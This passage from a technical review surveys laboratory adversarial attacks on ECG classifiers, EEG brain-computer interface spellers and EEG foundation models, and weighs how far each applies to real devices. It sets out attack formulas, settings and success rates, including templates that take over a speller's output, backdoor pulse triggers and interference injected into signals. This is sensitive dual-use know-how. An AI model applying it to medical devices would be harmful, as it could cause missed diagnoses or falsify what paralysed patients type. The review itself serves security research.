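These experiments cannot quantify the risk to a hospital that buys a diagnostic product with regulatory clearance. Finlayson, Ma and Bortsova and their colleagues all used the same Kaggle retinal images and ChestX-Ray14 X-rays, so their agreement that attacks work is less independent than three separate papers would suggest. The teams also attacked research models that they had trained themselves, on data that anyone can download. A manufacturer may have private data and a customised design, and the results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest that an outsider's attack would then be much less effective, though the size of the reduction for any given product is unknown.

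The experimenters also fed the altered image directly to the network. In a hospital, the file first passes through other software, which may resize, crop or compress it, or change its contrast. Each step could remove a perturbation of one or two grey levels. An attacker who knew the steps could account for them when calculating the perturbation, as the patch-makers did with rotation and scaling.

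Accuracy on a test set also doesn't measure harm to patients. Some products only move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every scan, so a drop to 0% accuracy would delay some diagnoses. If a product gives an answer that nobody checks, the same drop would cause missed diagnoses. The test sets don't contain the usual mix of patients either. Hirano and colleagues used equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia X-rays, a ratio few clinics see.

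Laboratory figures can also understate the risk, because a careful attacker might do better than the researchers did. When Bortsova and colleagues reviewed the field, they found no published study of medical imaging that explicitly stated what its attacker could know and do, and many that had not tuned the strength of their attacks. They suggested that the manufacturer or another organisation could privately test a closed product under the most likely forms of attack. For the results to apply to a particular hospital, the test would have to run on the finished product, with its own image processing, and use scans from that hospital's machines.

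## Laboratory attacks on electrocardiogram models

An ECG recorder measures the heart's voltage a few hundred times a second and plots the readings as a line. Doctors read the line's shape and the spacing of its peaks, so they can easily spot the changes made by attack methods from image research. One such method, PGD, moves each reading up or down according to the sign of its gradient, regardless of the neighbouring readings. This can leave a faint texture on an X-ray, but on an ECG it leaves small square steps that a heart doesn't produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* that a physician would probably recognise such a tracing as fake, and they designed an attack that avoids the steps.

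### Smoothing the perturbation

Their program searches only among smooth perturbations. It keeps a list of numbers, θ, with one entry for each reading in the tracing. Before adding these numbers to the tracing, it replaces each one with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, so a neighbour d places away gets a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the curve. A set of weights like this is called a Gaussian kernel. The program uses five kernels, covering between 5 and 19 readings, and averages the five results:

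x′ = x + (1/5) · Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

Here x is the original tracing, x′ is the altered one, K is a kernel that covers sᵢ readings with spread σᵢ, and ⊛ is convolution, the averaging operation. The recordings have 300 readings per second, so the widest kernel covers about 63 milliseconds.

The kernels remove jagged changes and keep broad ones. If the entries of θ alternate between +10 and −10, they nearly cancel and the averages are smaller than 1. If 20 entries in a row are +10, the averages in the middle of the run stay at 10.

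Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would remove much of what made it work. Han and colleagues instead ran PGD on θ itself:

θ ← Clip( θ + α · sign(∇_θ L(x′, y)) )

The gradient now measures how the loss changes after the averaging, so the program searches for a smooth change that misleads the network. Clip keeps every entry of θ between −ε and ε. An average of numbers in that range is also within it, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the limit. Han and colleagues set ε to 10, started from 20 steps of ordinary PGD, and ran 40 more steps on θ.

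### How often the attack worked

The recordings came from a public competition held in 2017 by PhysioNet, an archive of medical signals. It supplied 8,528 single-lead tracings of 9 to about 60 seconds. A single-lead tracing shows the heart from one angle, as a smartwatch does. The competition sorted the tracings into normal rhythm (5,076), atrial fibrillation (758), other abnormal rhythms (2,415) and noise (279). Atrial fibrillation, or AF, is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

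Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network from the competition, which they trained on 90% of the recordings and tested on the rest. The network classified 88% of unaltered tracings correctly. The attack changed the label of 74% of the test tracings it had originally classified correctly. An attack on an AF tracing counted as successful only if the network labeled the tracing "normal", while any wrong label counted for the other three classes.

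Reading AF as normal is a dangerous error, since the patient may go without treatment that prevents a stroke.

The final paper, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the network mistook normal tracings for AF in 74% of cases, but in the preprint the 74% includes all types of tracing and all wrong labels.

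White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' imaging models to zero, whereas the ECG model still classified about a quarter of these tracings correctly. Smoothing rules out many perturbations that ordinary PGD could use, which may explain part of the difference. The result applies to this attack at this budget, and a stronger attack could fool the model on more tracings.

### What the clinicians noticed

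Han and colleagues asked two specialists, one in general medicine and one in the heart's electrical activity, to judge whether the original and altered tracings in each of 250 pairs showed the same class of rhythm. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. The preprint also states that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the altered tracings, but that number is the specialists' same-class rate. The attack's success rate was 74%.

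In another test the specialists had to pick out the altered tracing from each of 100 pairs. They found 95% of those made with ordinary PGD and 62% of those made with the smooth attack. Guessing would give about 50%. On the smooth attack, the heart-rhythm specialist scored 65% and the other doctor 59%. The chance of getting 65 or more out of 100 right by guessing is less than 1 in 500, so the smooth perturbations were hard to see but still detectable.

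The altered tracing would probably be harder to catch in a clinic, where the doctor would have neither the original for comparison nor a reason to suspect a forgery. But two specialists are too few to show how well doctors in general would spot one.

### Whether adversarial tracings are rare

Han and colleagues tested whether only a few exact sequences of readings could fool the network, in which case a little electrical noise would spoil an attack. They added random noise to an adversarial tracing, smoothed the perturbation again and clipped it to the maximum allowed size. They did this 1,000 times with one tracing, and the network misread all 1,000 results. When they did the same with all the tracings that had fooled the network, 87.6% still produced adversarial examples.

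The 1,000 altered tracings formed a band around the original. Where two of them crossed, the team joined the left half of one to the right half of the other, and the network misread the hybrids too. The team also made 1,000 new tracings by picking random values inside the band and smoothing the result, and the network misread every one.

This fits the finding by Goodfellow and colleagues that wrong answers fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. However, the test was milder than the noise's standard deviation of 5 implies, because smoothing reduces that to about 1.5 and each noisy tracing kept most of the perturbation that had already worked. The result suggests that an attack could survive small errors in delivery, but it does not show that ordinary noise would cause the same mistakes.

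### Smoothness as a measure of visibility

A perturbation budget limits how far each reading moves but not the shape of the change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, showed why this matters by plotting the same altered data as a greyscale image and as a line graph. The change was hard to see in the image but stood out in the graph.

They measured visibility by taking the difference between each value of the perturbation δ and the one before it, then calculating the variance of those differences:

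d_smooth(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

Gradual perturbations score lower than jagged ones. Chen and colleagues wrote that a score of zero means the whole tracing has moved up or down by a constant. A steady slope would also score zero, because its differences are all equal, and it would look like the slow drift that a loose electrode can cause. A large change that builds up slowly can score as low as a small one, so in one version of the attack they added a small penalty for the perturbation's overall size.

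Soft-DTW, an existing tool for comparing curves, took 12.28 seconds for each step of the attack, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness score.

Chen and colleagues' attack searches for the least visible change that produces a chosen label, so *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, a 2022 paper, compares it to the Carlini-Wagner method. Chen's team used the same PhysioNet recordings as Han's team but attacked a different network, with 34 layers. When they penalised only the perturbation's size, success rates ranged from 95% to 100% across the 12 combinations of original and target class. When they combined the size penalty with a smoothness penalty, every attack succeeded. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 74% in Han's study, because Chen's attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change a reading.

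The team then recruited 57 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 9,000 judgements. For each judgement, participants saw an original tracing and two altered versions, and chose the version closer to the original. They chose the version made with the smoothness score in 81% of comparisons with the version that penalised size alone, and in 60% of comparisons with the combined version. Smoothness is therefore a better guide than size to what people see in a line graph, but the study could not establish that the smooth alterations were invisible, because participants always had to choose between two altered versions.

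Three cardiologists also classified 12 original and 36 altered tracings in random order. All three gave every altered tracing the same class as its original, including those made without the smoothness score, so the test provided no evidence that smoothness affects diagnosis. The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but thought the instrument might have caused them. Chen and colleagues suggested that most of the perturbations fell in the valleys of the line, while cardiologists judge rhythm by the distance between peaks.

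An attacker may therefore not need an invisible perturbation, since ECGs often contain interference from movement, poor contact and mains electricity.

### Interfering with a recording in progress

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had the finished recording and could fit a perturbation to it. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who interferes with the signal while the device is recording. This attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts and cannot see the heartbeats in advance. The device also filters out slow drift and the 50 or 60 Hz interference from mains electricity, which might remove part of the perturbation.

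Their program handles unknown timing by shifting the perturbation by random amounts during the search and keeping changes that work on average over the shifts. Adversarial patches were designed the same way, using random positions and angles. The program also removes any part of the perturbation below 0.05 Hz or at mains frequency, so the device's filter has little left to remove. It requires the perturbation to exceed a minimum size, because larger perturbations are more likely to work on other people's tracings.

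For each of the 12 combinations of original and target class, Chen and colleagues made 10 perturbations, each from a single tracing. They passed each perturbation through one of two filters, then added it to 100 randomly chosen tracings of the same original class, with 200 random shifts. The average success rate was 99.64% with the filter used in the search and nearly the same with a more typical ECG filter.

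Chen and colleagues did all of this work on a computer, without sending any perturbation through the air, a wire or an electrode. Earlier researchers had disturbed the readings of cardiac devices with electromagnetic waves, but Chen's team lacked the equipment to repeat that experiment, so they simulated the delays and filters by editing stored recordings.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The perturbation covered the full 30 seconds of the recording, and in most cases the success rate fell a lot as the team shortened it towards 5 seconds. The team tested each perturbation only on tracings of the class it came from, so the attacker had to know the patient's actual rhythm. The cardiologists judged only tracings from the first kind of attack, so nobody checked whether these larger, general-purpose perturbations would look suspicious.

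### A test with real hardware

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, carried out a physical attack on a volunteer with a healthy heart. They attached an electrode to the volunteer's chest and wired their own signal generator between the ECG sensor and the converter that turns the voltage into numbers. The generator monitored the ECG for 5 seconds, detected the heartbeats, then added a short adversarial signal in time with the pulse.

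The target network classified one heartbeat at a time. Ono and colleagues made one signal to imitate premature beats from the heart's upper chambers and another to imitate those from the lower chambers. On stored recordings, the signals produced the intended label 65.4% and 56.2% of the time, respectively.

The researchers used the hardware to inject each signal 40 times in a two-minute trial, and repeated the trial 10 times. On average, the upper-chamber signal produced about 5 extra false beats per trial and the lower-chamber signal about 3, success rates of roughly 12% and 8%. Even without an attack, the network found nearly 12 upper-chamber beats per trial in a volunteer who should have had none. The upper-chamber signal raised that number to about 16.

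Ono and colleagues attributed some of the loss to hardware noise. Their generator also stretched each signal to match the average gap between heartbeats over 5 seconds, so the signal fits poorly when the gaps vary. A signal that lands on a tall peak can change the height of the whole beat, which may also spoil the attack.

The signals were also large, at about 19% and 40% of the height of a heartbeat. Ono and colleagues acknowledged that a specialist looking at the tracing would become suspicious. They concluded that the attack would need a member of hospital staff who could reach the device and knew the network's details.

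The same adversarial signals worked far less well through a wire than on stored recordings, even though the wire gave the attacker close control. An attacker using radio interference from across a room would have less control. The wired result does not directly test the 99.64% that Chen and colleagues reported, because Ono's network read single beats and the perturbations were much shorter.

### Universal attacks on 12-lead recordings

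Hospitals usually diagnose heart disease from 12-lead ECGs, which use electrodes on the limbs and chest to show the heart from 12 angles. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) looked for a single perturbation that would mislead a 12-lead model for any patient. They say the usual limit on perturbations is 10 microvolts, which they attribute to Han's study, and report that this is too tight for such an attack because heartbeats differ too much from person to person.

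This is plausible, but *SCAR* reports no results for it. When Jia and Liao varied the limit for five of the chest leads, they started at 20 microvolts and kept the other leads at 100. The idea does fit with earlier work. Han's perturbations were small because the program made a new one for each tracing, and Chen and colleagues imposed a minimum size to get perturbations that worked on other people. Universal perturbations for medical images also had to be several times stronger than those made for one image.

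Jia and Liao allowed changes of 100 microvolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and 200 in the other chest leads. They kept the perturbation below 15 Hz and smoothed it over about 50 milliseconds. Like Han's method, theirs applied the smoothing during the search. For comparison, they ran a standard universal attack with the same limits and smoothed its result only at the end. Both attacks used a convolutional network trained on PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead recordings. The table gives the share of labels that each attack changed.

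| Recordings and target network | Smoothed at the end | *SCAR* |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, same network | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| PTB-XL, ResNet | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| PTB-XL, partly a transformer | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.1% | 35.4% |

Smoothing during the search made a large difference only against the ResNet, and the simpler attack did slightly better against the transformer model. Both attacks were less than half as successful on recordings from the other two collections. An attacker whose model was trained on one hospital's data should therefore expect much worse results at another hospital.

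Of the successful *SCAR* attacks, 90.2% made the model classify the tracing as myocardial infarction, or heart attack. Jia and Liao explain that the perturbation raises the ST segment, the part of the line just after the main spike, and doctors recognise many heart attacks by this rise. The changes they allowed are also close to the elevations that doctors treat as a warning sign.

This makes *SCAR* a doubtful example of an adversarial attack. If a cardiologist would also see a heart attack in the altered tracing, the network has read it correctly and the attacker has faked the signs of one, much like painting a tumour into a CT scan. Jia and Liao see this as an advantage, because such a tracing could deceive the doctor as well as the software. They write that cardiologists found the changes plausible, but don't report how many cardiologists took part or how many tracings they examined. They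 also don't explain how one fixed pattern lines up with heartbeats that come at different moments in different patients.

Jia and Liao say that with a stricter limit of 5 Hz, people cannot tell the perturbed ECG from the original by eye. They report no success rate for that version, so it is still unknown whether a universal perturbation for ECGs can be both invisible and effective.

### Wearables, black-box attacks and identity checks

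Researchers still use the tailored smooth attack as a test. *CPR* (2025), a paper on defences that shares an author with *SCAR*, calls it a severe threat because the perturbation imitates the shapes of a real heartbeat.

*Beyond Input Stability*, a preprint on cardiac wearables, tested a random forest, a much simpler kind of model that combines the votes of many decision trees and could run on a small device. On 87,906 heartbeats from a public collection, it caught 96.2% of abnormal beats before any attack. It caught 50.9% under FGSM and 45.3% under a transfer attack from a substitute model. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so an FGSM attack on them must estimate one or borrow it from another model. A simple model therefore isn't much safer just because it isn't a neural network. The experiment used stored heartbeats, not a working wearable.

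Researchers have also run black-box attacks on a heart-rhythm network, in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*.

Some systems use the heartbeat to identify a person, so an error lets in an impostor rather than affecting a diagnosis. *A novel dictionary attack on ECG authentication system using adversarial optimization* (2025) describes artificial heartbeats that get past such a check. They worked for an average of 20% of users when the system was set to accept only 1% of strangers, and for up to 62% when the attacker had five attempts.

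Published attacks on ECG foundation models are hard to find. ECG models built from the same network may share weaknesses, as happened with image models, but this needs testing.

### Watches, hospital monitors and implants

The evidence applies most directly to watches and other single-lead devices, some of which send recordings to a server for analysis. Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both attacked networks trained on short single-lead tracings, though neither team attacked the software in a watch that people can buy. An attacker who could change a recording on its way to the server could probably fit a perturbation to it, if they had the model or a close copy. According to Medical Xpress, Han and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker would need direct access to the device's data, which is unlikely in practice. Both teams used the same PhysioNet recordings, so their results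 provide less independent evidence than results from two separate datasets would.

A hospital monitor reads the heart continuously, so an attacker would have to interfere with the signal in real time or break into the network that carries it. The only physical test among these studies had a low success rate, even with a wired connection to the equipment. Staff can also see the tracing and examine the patient, although a nurse might mistake a perturbation for a loose electrode. The danger is greater when software reviews long recordings and people look only at the tracings it flags, because an attack that makes atrial fibrillation look normal could go unnoticed.

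Han and colleagues named pacemakers and defibrillators as possible targets, but none of these experiments attacked one. Both devices typically sense the heart through wires inside or close to it, and this signal differs from the one recorded on the skin. Many also use fixed rules about heart rate and beat shape instead of a neural network. A perturbation that makes a network misclassify skin recordings is therefore not evidence that anyone could make an implant give a wrong shock. Some implants only record the heart and send the tracings out for analysis. Their risk is closer to that of a watch, because an attacker could alter the recording after it leaves the body.

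## Laboratory attacks on brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface outputs a letter or a command instead of a diagnosis, so a successful attack changes what a person appears to say or do. Researchers have studied these attacks most closely in spellers, programs that let people type by looking at characters on a screen while scalp electrodes record their EEG. Spellers can let people with severe paralysis communicate, including those paralyzed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

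### How two spellers find a letter

A P300 speller shows a grid of 26 letters and 10 other symbols in six rows and six columns. The user stares at one character while the program lights up the rows and columns one at a time in random order. When a rare event that a person is waiting for happens, the voltage on the scalp rises about 250 to 500 milliseconds later, a response called the P300. In each round of 12 flashes, only two light up the user's character, one for its row and one for its column, and those two evoke a P300. A classifier estimates how likely each flash is to have evoked a P300, and the speller types the character where the row and column with the highest estimates cross.

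A single P300 is hard to pick out from the brain's other activity, so the speller runs up to 15 rounds per character. Each flash and the pause after it take 175 milliseconds, so 15 rounds take 31.5 seconds. Fewer rounds make typing faster but less accurate.

The other common type uses the steady-state visual evoked potential, or SSVEP. When someone looks at a flickering light, the EEG picks up a rhythm of the same frequency. An SSVEP speller makes each of its 40 characters flicker at its own frequency, from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz, and finds the frequency that best matches the recording:

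f* = arg max ρ(X, Y_f)

Here X is the recording from several electrodes, and Y_f is a set of sine and cosine waves at frequency f and its multiples up to 5f. The program finds the weighted mix of electrodes and the weighted mix of waves that correlate most strongly, and ρ is that correlation. The speller types the character whose frequency gives the highest ρ. Because all the characters flicker at once, this is much faster than waiting for rows and columns to light up in turn.

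### A template prepared in advance

A speller processes EEG as it arrives, so an attacker who needs the whole recording to compute a perturbation will finish too late to alter the signal. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by computing a fixed template from earlier recordings of the same user. An attacker could then add the template to new EEG as it arrives.

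For the P300 speller, the researchers took each training recording of a flash that the user was ignoring and calculated the change that would push the classifier towards the answer "target". They scaled these changes to equal size, added them together, filtered the sum and kept the first 350 milliseconds. Adding the changes together treats the classifier as roughly linear, but the attack worked even though the classifier wasn't.

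In one example, the user wants to type "7", in the last row and third column, and the attacker wants "Z", in the fifth row and second column. The attacker adds the template whenever the fifth row or the second column lights up. The template lasts two flashes, so it also overlaps the next flash, but it starts at the wrong moment to make that one look like a target. The classifier gives the fifth row and the second column the highest scores, so the speller types "Z". The same template works for all 36 characters because the timing determines which character is typed.

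The SSVEP attack needs a separate template for each character. For a template δ and the attacker's chosen frequency f̂, Zhang and colleagues searched for the δ that maximises

Σ tr S(X + δ, Y_f̂) − α · ‖δ‖

over the user's training recordings X. The term tr S adds up the squared correlations between the altered recording and the reference waves, and α penalises large templates. They kept only frequencies from 7 to 90 Hz in the template, the same range that the speller's own filter lets through. The result looks like a faint rhythm at the attacker's frequency.

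### How much control the attacker gained

The P300 test used public recordings of two people who each spelled 100 test characters. With 15 rounds, the speller typed the right character 91% of the time for one person and 93% for the other. Under attack, accuracy fell to 4.0% and 4.9%, and the speller typed the attacker's character 95.0% and 90.7% of the time. The attacker and the user want the same character in about one case in 36, or 2.8%, so the user had almost no control left. Gaussian noise with the same energy as the template left accuracy at 92% and 91%.

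Extra rounds make the speller more reliable for the user, but they also helped the attacker, because each round gives two more chances to add the template. With only five rounds, the attacker's character appeared 82.5% and 71.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on a public set of recordings from eight people with ALS.

They measured the size of the perturbation with the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), which compares the power of the original EEG with the power of the change:

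SPR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / perturbation power)

A higher SPR means a smaller perturbation. The perturbation has a tenth of the signal's amplitude at 20 dB, about an eighteenth at 25 dB, and about a thirty-second at 30 dB. With 15 rounds, the P300 templates had an SPR of 21.0 dB for one person and 25.6 dB for the other during the stretches that the attacker changed, and 25.9 and 30.5 dB over the whole recording.

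For the SSVEP speller, Zhang and colleagues used one block of 40 recordings per user to make the templates and the other 200 recordings to test them. They also tried adding a sine wave at one of the 40 flicker frequencies, chosen at random. Its SPR was 25 dB, close to that of the templates. The table shows how often the speller typed the character the user wanted and how often it typed the one the attacker wanted.

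| User | No attack: user's character | Random sine wave: user's character | Template: user's character | Template: attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 90% | 58% | 3% | 100% |
| 32 | 87% | 59% | 3% | 100% |
| 34 | 80% | 48% | 3% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 68% | 7% | 95% |
| 22 | 82% | 74% | 11% | 91% |
| 12 | 90% | 78% | 26% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% | 44% | 58% |
| 25 | 90% | 84% | 78% | 17% |

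The attacker controlled six of the eight users' spellers at least 70% of the time, but the attack partly failed on user 3 and largely failed on user 25. Zhang and colleagues attribute this variation to individual differences. The three users whose spellers the attacker controlled completely were also the three whom a random sine wave disturbed most, and user 25 was the least affected by both. One possible explanation is that people whose brains follow the flicker strongly are harder to attack, although eight users are too few to be sure.

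Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) speller by at most three percentage points. A sine wave lowered it far more and required no knowledge of the user, so even an unsophisticated attacker could make the speller unreliable. To choose which character appears, an attacker needs a template.

### Limits of the speller experiments

All of these results come from stored recordings. Nobody added a template to a person's EEG while they were using a speller.

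The SSVEP users were the eight with the highest accuracy out of 35, so the results describe people for whom the speller works well. People with a weaker response to the flicker might be easier to control, so this choice doesn't necessarily exaggerate the attack.

The attacker also needs EEG from the particular user, recorded while they use the speller. Zhang and colleagues suggested that transfer between people might remove this need. For the P300 speller, the attacker must also know exactly when each row and column lights up. As the delay in adding the template grew, the attacker's success fell quickly and the user's accuracy recovered, so hiding the flash times might protect a P300 speller. The SSVEP template still worked fairly well when delayed, because a steady rhythm keeps its frequency when it starts late.

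Zhang and colleagues judged from plots that people would hardly notice the changes. They did not ask EEG specialists to look for altered recordings, whereas Han and colleagues did ask specialists to do this with ECGs. SPR measures only the size of a change, and the ECG studies showed that its shape also affects whether people notice it.

Neither speller used a deep network. The SSVEP speller used only the correlation formula. The P300 classifier combined filters that mix the electrodes' signals, a geometric measure of how those signals vary together, and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Most practical spellers use designs like these. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the P300 classifier in software that can compute gradients, which let them attack it much as they would a deep network.

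### Attacks on neural-network decoders

The first attacks on EEG networks came a year earlier. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) attacked three convolutional networks: DeepCNN, ShallowCNN and EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 parameters. The networks' three tasks were detecting a P300, detecting the brain's response to an error, and telling which of four movements a person was imagining (left hand, right hand, feet or tongue).

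Zhang and Wu used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) but replaced the correct label it requires with the network's own prediction, because an attacker doesn't know what the user is thinking.

The table gives EEGNet's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on each class. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on the first two tasks and 25% on imagined movement. The attacker in the last three rows knew the training data but not the network, and trained a substitute network on that data.

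| Condition | P300 | Error response | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.2% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Random noise of the same size | 79.0% | 74.4% | 65.5% |
| White-box attack | 22.0% | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| EEGNet substitute | 24.9% | 40.7% | 23.1% |
| DeepCNN substitute | 30.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| ShallowCNN substitute | 65.4% | 67.0% | 35.9% |

As with medical images, the attack worked best when the attacker correctly guessed the target's design. For P300 detection, Zhang and Wu found that perturbations for EEGNet and DeepCNN concentrated their energy in similar places, while those for ShallowCNN spread it over nearly all frequencies and times. These similarities and differences fit the pattern in the P300 column.

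They also simulated an attacker who buys a device, feeds it recordings and trains a substitute network on its outputs. This attack was less reliable. Balanced accuracy on the P300 task fell from 71.8% to 41.9% when the device and the substitute both used EEGNet, but DeepCNN's accuracy on the error task fell only from 74.6% to 71.1% when the substitute was a ShallowCNN.

Averaging several responses, a common way to get a clearer P300, did not protect the networks. With 10 responses averaged, EEGNet scored 96.8% on clean data, 30.0% when the attacker altered each response before averaging, and 3.2% when the attacker altered the average itself. A classical pipeline was more resistant to perturbations computed for the three networks. Its balanced accuracy was 89.3% on clean averaged data, 77.8% with random noise, and 55.0% to 69.6% with those perturbations. But Zhang and colleagues took nearly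 complete control of a similar pipeline in 2020 by attacking it directly, so resistance to perturbations made for other models is weak evidence that older methods are safe.

These 2019 attacks need the complete recording before they can start. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, called this a major limitation and computed universal perturbations that an attacker can add from the start of any recording. Their program adjusts one pattern to raise the network's average error over the training set, while limiting how much each reading can change.

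When each network was trained and tested on the same person, the fixed pattern lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 79% to 50% on P300 detection and from 61% to 25% on imagined movement. A network that gave the same answer every time would get the same scores. On the P300 task, the pattern pushed nearly every recording into the rarer class, "target". Zhang and Wu's tailored perturbations drove scores well below those of the fixed pattern because they could push each recording away from its correct answer. A speller that labelled every flash a target could not single out a letter, so a universal pattern applied throughout would stop the speller from working. The 2020 template let the attacker control the speller because the attacker added it only at chosen flashes.

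The universal patterns were also larger, with Liu and colleagues allowing changes of up to 0.2 on the scale of the normalised signal, compared with Zhang and Wu's 0.1 or 0.05. Random noise with the 0.2 limit lowered EEGNet's score on imagined movement from 61% to 48%, so part of the damage on that task comes from size alone. In tests on new people, the patterns' SPR ranged from 17.7 to 23.5 dB.

They also tried adding the same signal to every electrode, which would be easier to do outside the laboratory than giving each electrode its own. This lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy on P300 detection only to 66% and left ShallowCNN's score on imagined movement at 74%, the same as without an attack.

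### Pulses, square waves and interference through the air

A backdoor removes most of the timing problem. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng and colleagues (2020) used a train of narrow, regularly spaced pulses as the trigger. The attacker first plants the pulses in the training data. When the attacker later adds them while the device records, the model outputs the attacker's chosen class regardless of what the user intends.

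The pulses don't depend on the recording, the electrode or the moment when the recording starts. For these reasons, the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) called this the most practical attack on a BCI to date. However, the attacker must be able to tamper with the training data. Many interfaces learn from a calibration session with each new user, and an attacker who could reach the equipment during that session might be able to do so.

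The same review describes an attack on SSVEP spellers that uses a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between two levels. A square wave contains its own frequency and odd multiples of that frequency. The speller's reference waves cover the same frequencies, so the square wave matches them well in the formula that picks the character. An attacker can also generate it easily, without solving an optimisation problem for each user. Zhang and colleagues' sine-wave test shows how sensitive these spellers are to a regular signal.

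Dutta (2020), in *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers for Communication*, proposed sending such a signal through the air. An attacker who knows the flicker frequencies would produce electromagnetic noise near the user. The electrodes would pick it up, and the speller would type "YES" when the user meant "NO". Dutta presented this as a possibility and reported no experiment. Consumer headsets might be the easiest targets because they have noisy signals and limited shielding.

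Interference in a room tends to reach all the electrodes at once in similar form, which resembles the condition in which Liu and colleagues' attack on networks lost much of its strength. EEG devices also measure the difference between each electrode and a reference electrode, so whatever reaches both equally cancels out. An attack through the air would have to work despite this, and the wired ECG experiment by Ono and colleagues shows how much can go wrong between a computed signal and a recorded one. Some researchers have tried to build such limits into the computation, including Wang and colleagues, who published work on physically constrained attacks on brain-machine interfaces in 2022.

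Zhang and Wu imagined a different route. Many headsets send processed EEG to a phone, a computer or a server, and an attacker could add a jamming module at the transmitter or the receiver. Someone with that much access might find it simpler to replace the whole signal or change the typed text, but a small perturbation leaves the stored EEG looking genuine if anyone checks it later.

### Public encoders and compressed networks

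Developers of EEG software, like pathologists, have begun to use foundation models. One group trains and publishes a large encoder, a network that converts a recording into a list of features. Others adapt it to their own tasks and keep the resulting models private. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) asked in *SW-ProxyCE* whether an attacker could use the public encoder to fool a private model without querying it.

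Their attacker has the encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class. The attack runs the recordings through the encoder and averages the features of each class to get a typical example, or prototype. For a new recording x, it measures the similarity s_c between the recording's features and the prototype of each class c. It then treats these similarities as if they were a classifier's scores:

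L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) )

Here y is the correct class. One step of FGSM through the encoder raises L, which moves the recording away from its own class and towards the others. The attack also rescales the features before comparing them, so that features that vary a lot within a class don't dominate the comparison. On imagined movement with the encoder Neuro-GPT, rescaling increased the drop in balanced accuracy from 15.6 to 25.7 percentage points.

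Cong and colleagues tested the attack on imagined-movement, emotion-recognition and seizure-detection tasks. It lowered the balanced accuracy of three general-purpose encoders by an average of 22.9 points, compared with 5.9 for an attack that ignores the task. The average drop was 31.8 points if the developer had trained only a final layer and 14.0 if the developer had retrained the whole network. An encoder built specifically for imagined movement had the largest drops, at 44 to 60 points.

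Bortsova and colleagues similarly found that attacks on medical imaging models transferred much better when the models shared a pretrained starting point. Retraining reduces this transfer but does not eliminate it.

The averages hide large differences, for example in seizure detection. When developers retrained the whole network and tested it on patients included in the training data, balanced accuracy fell under attack from 85.5% to 63.4% with one encoder, but only from 81.8% to 77.4% and from 64.0% to 60.6% with the other two. On new patients, the retrained detectors scored between 58.8% and 68.5% before any attack, compared with 50% for guessing, which left little room for an attack to lower their accuracy.

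In the main tests, the attacker's 20 recordings per class came from the same dataset as the target's training data. In a harder test on imagined movement, Cong and colleagues used 74 recordings per class from one person in a different dataset, made with different equipment. Balanced accuracy still fell by 6.6 to 32.4 points, so the attacker doesn't need data from the developer's own source. However, the attack requires the complete recording and its correct label, which makes it better suited to tampering with stored EEG, such as recordings awaiting analysis for seizures, than to hijacking a live speller.

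Portable devices have little computing power, so developers often shrink a network before installing it. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) examined whether shrinking a network makes it harder to attack. They deleted the smallest weights from two networks that recognise imagined movement (pruning) and, separately, stored the networks' numbers with 8 bits instead of 32 (quantisation).

EEGNet's accuracy was 57% to 58% on clean recordings and 23% to 24% under PGD, whether the network was full-size, half-pruned or 8-bit. With 70% of its weights removed, it scored 26% on clean recordings and 24% under attack. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, so the small drop is not evidence of resistance. ShallowConvNet, the other network, kept 42% accuracy under the same attack in every version that worked on clean data, so the design of the network mattered more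 than its compression.

Pruning made attacks slightly harder to transfer. When Rehman and Shafique computed attacks on the full-size networks and used them on the half-pruned ones, the attacks lost about 4% of their effect on EEGNet and 10% on ShallowConvNet. For 8-bit versions, the loss was 2% or less. They also ran 8-bit networks on a small commercial computer of the kind found in portable devices, and 95% to 98% of the outputs agreed with the simulation. An attacker with the full-size network can therefore use it to prepare an attack on the compressed version in a device.

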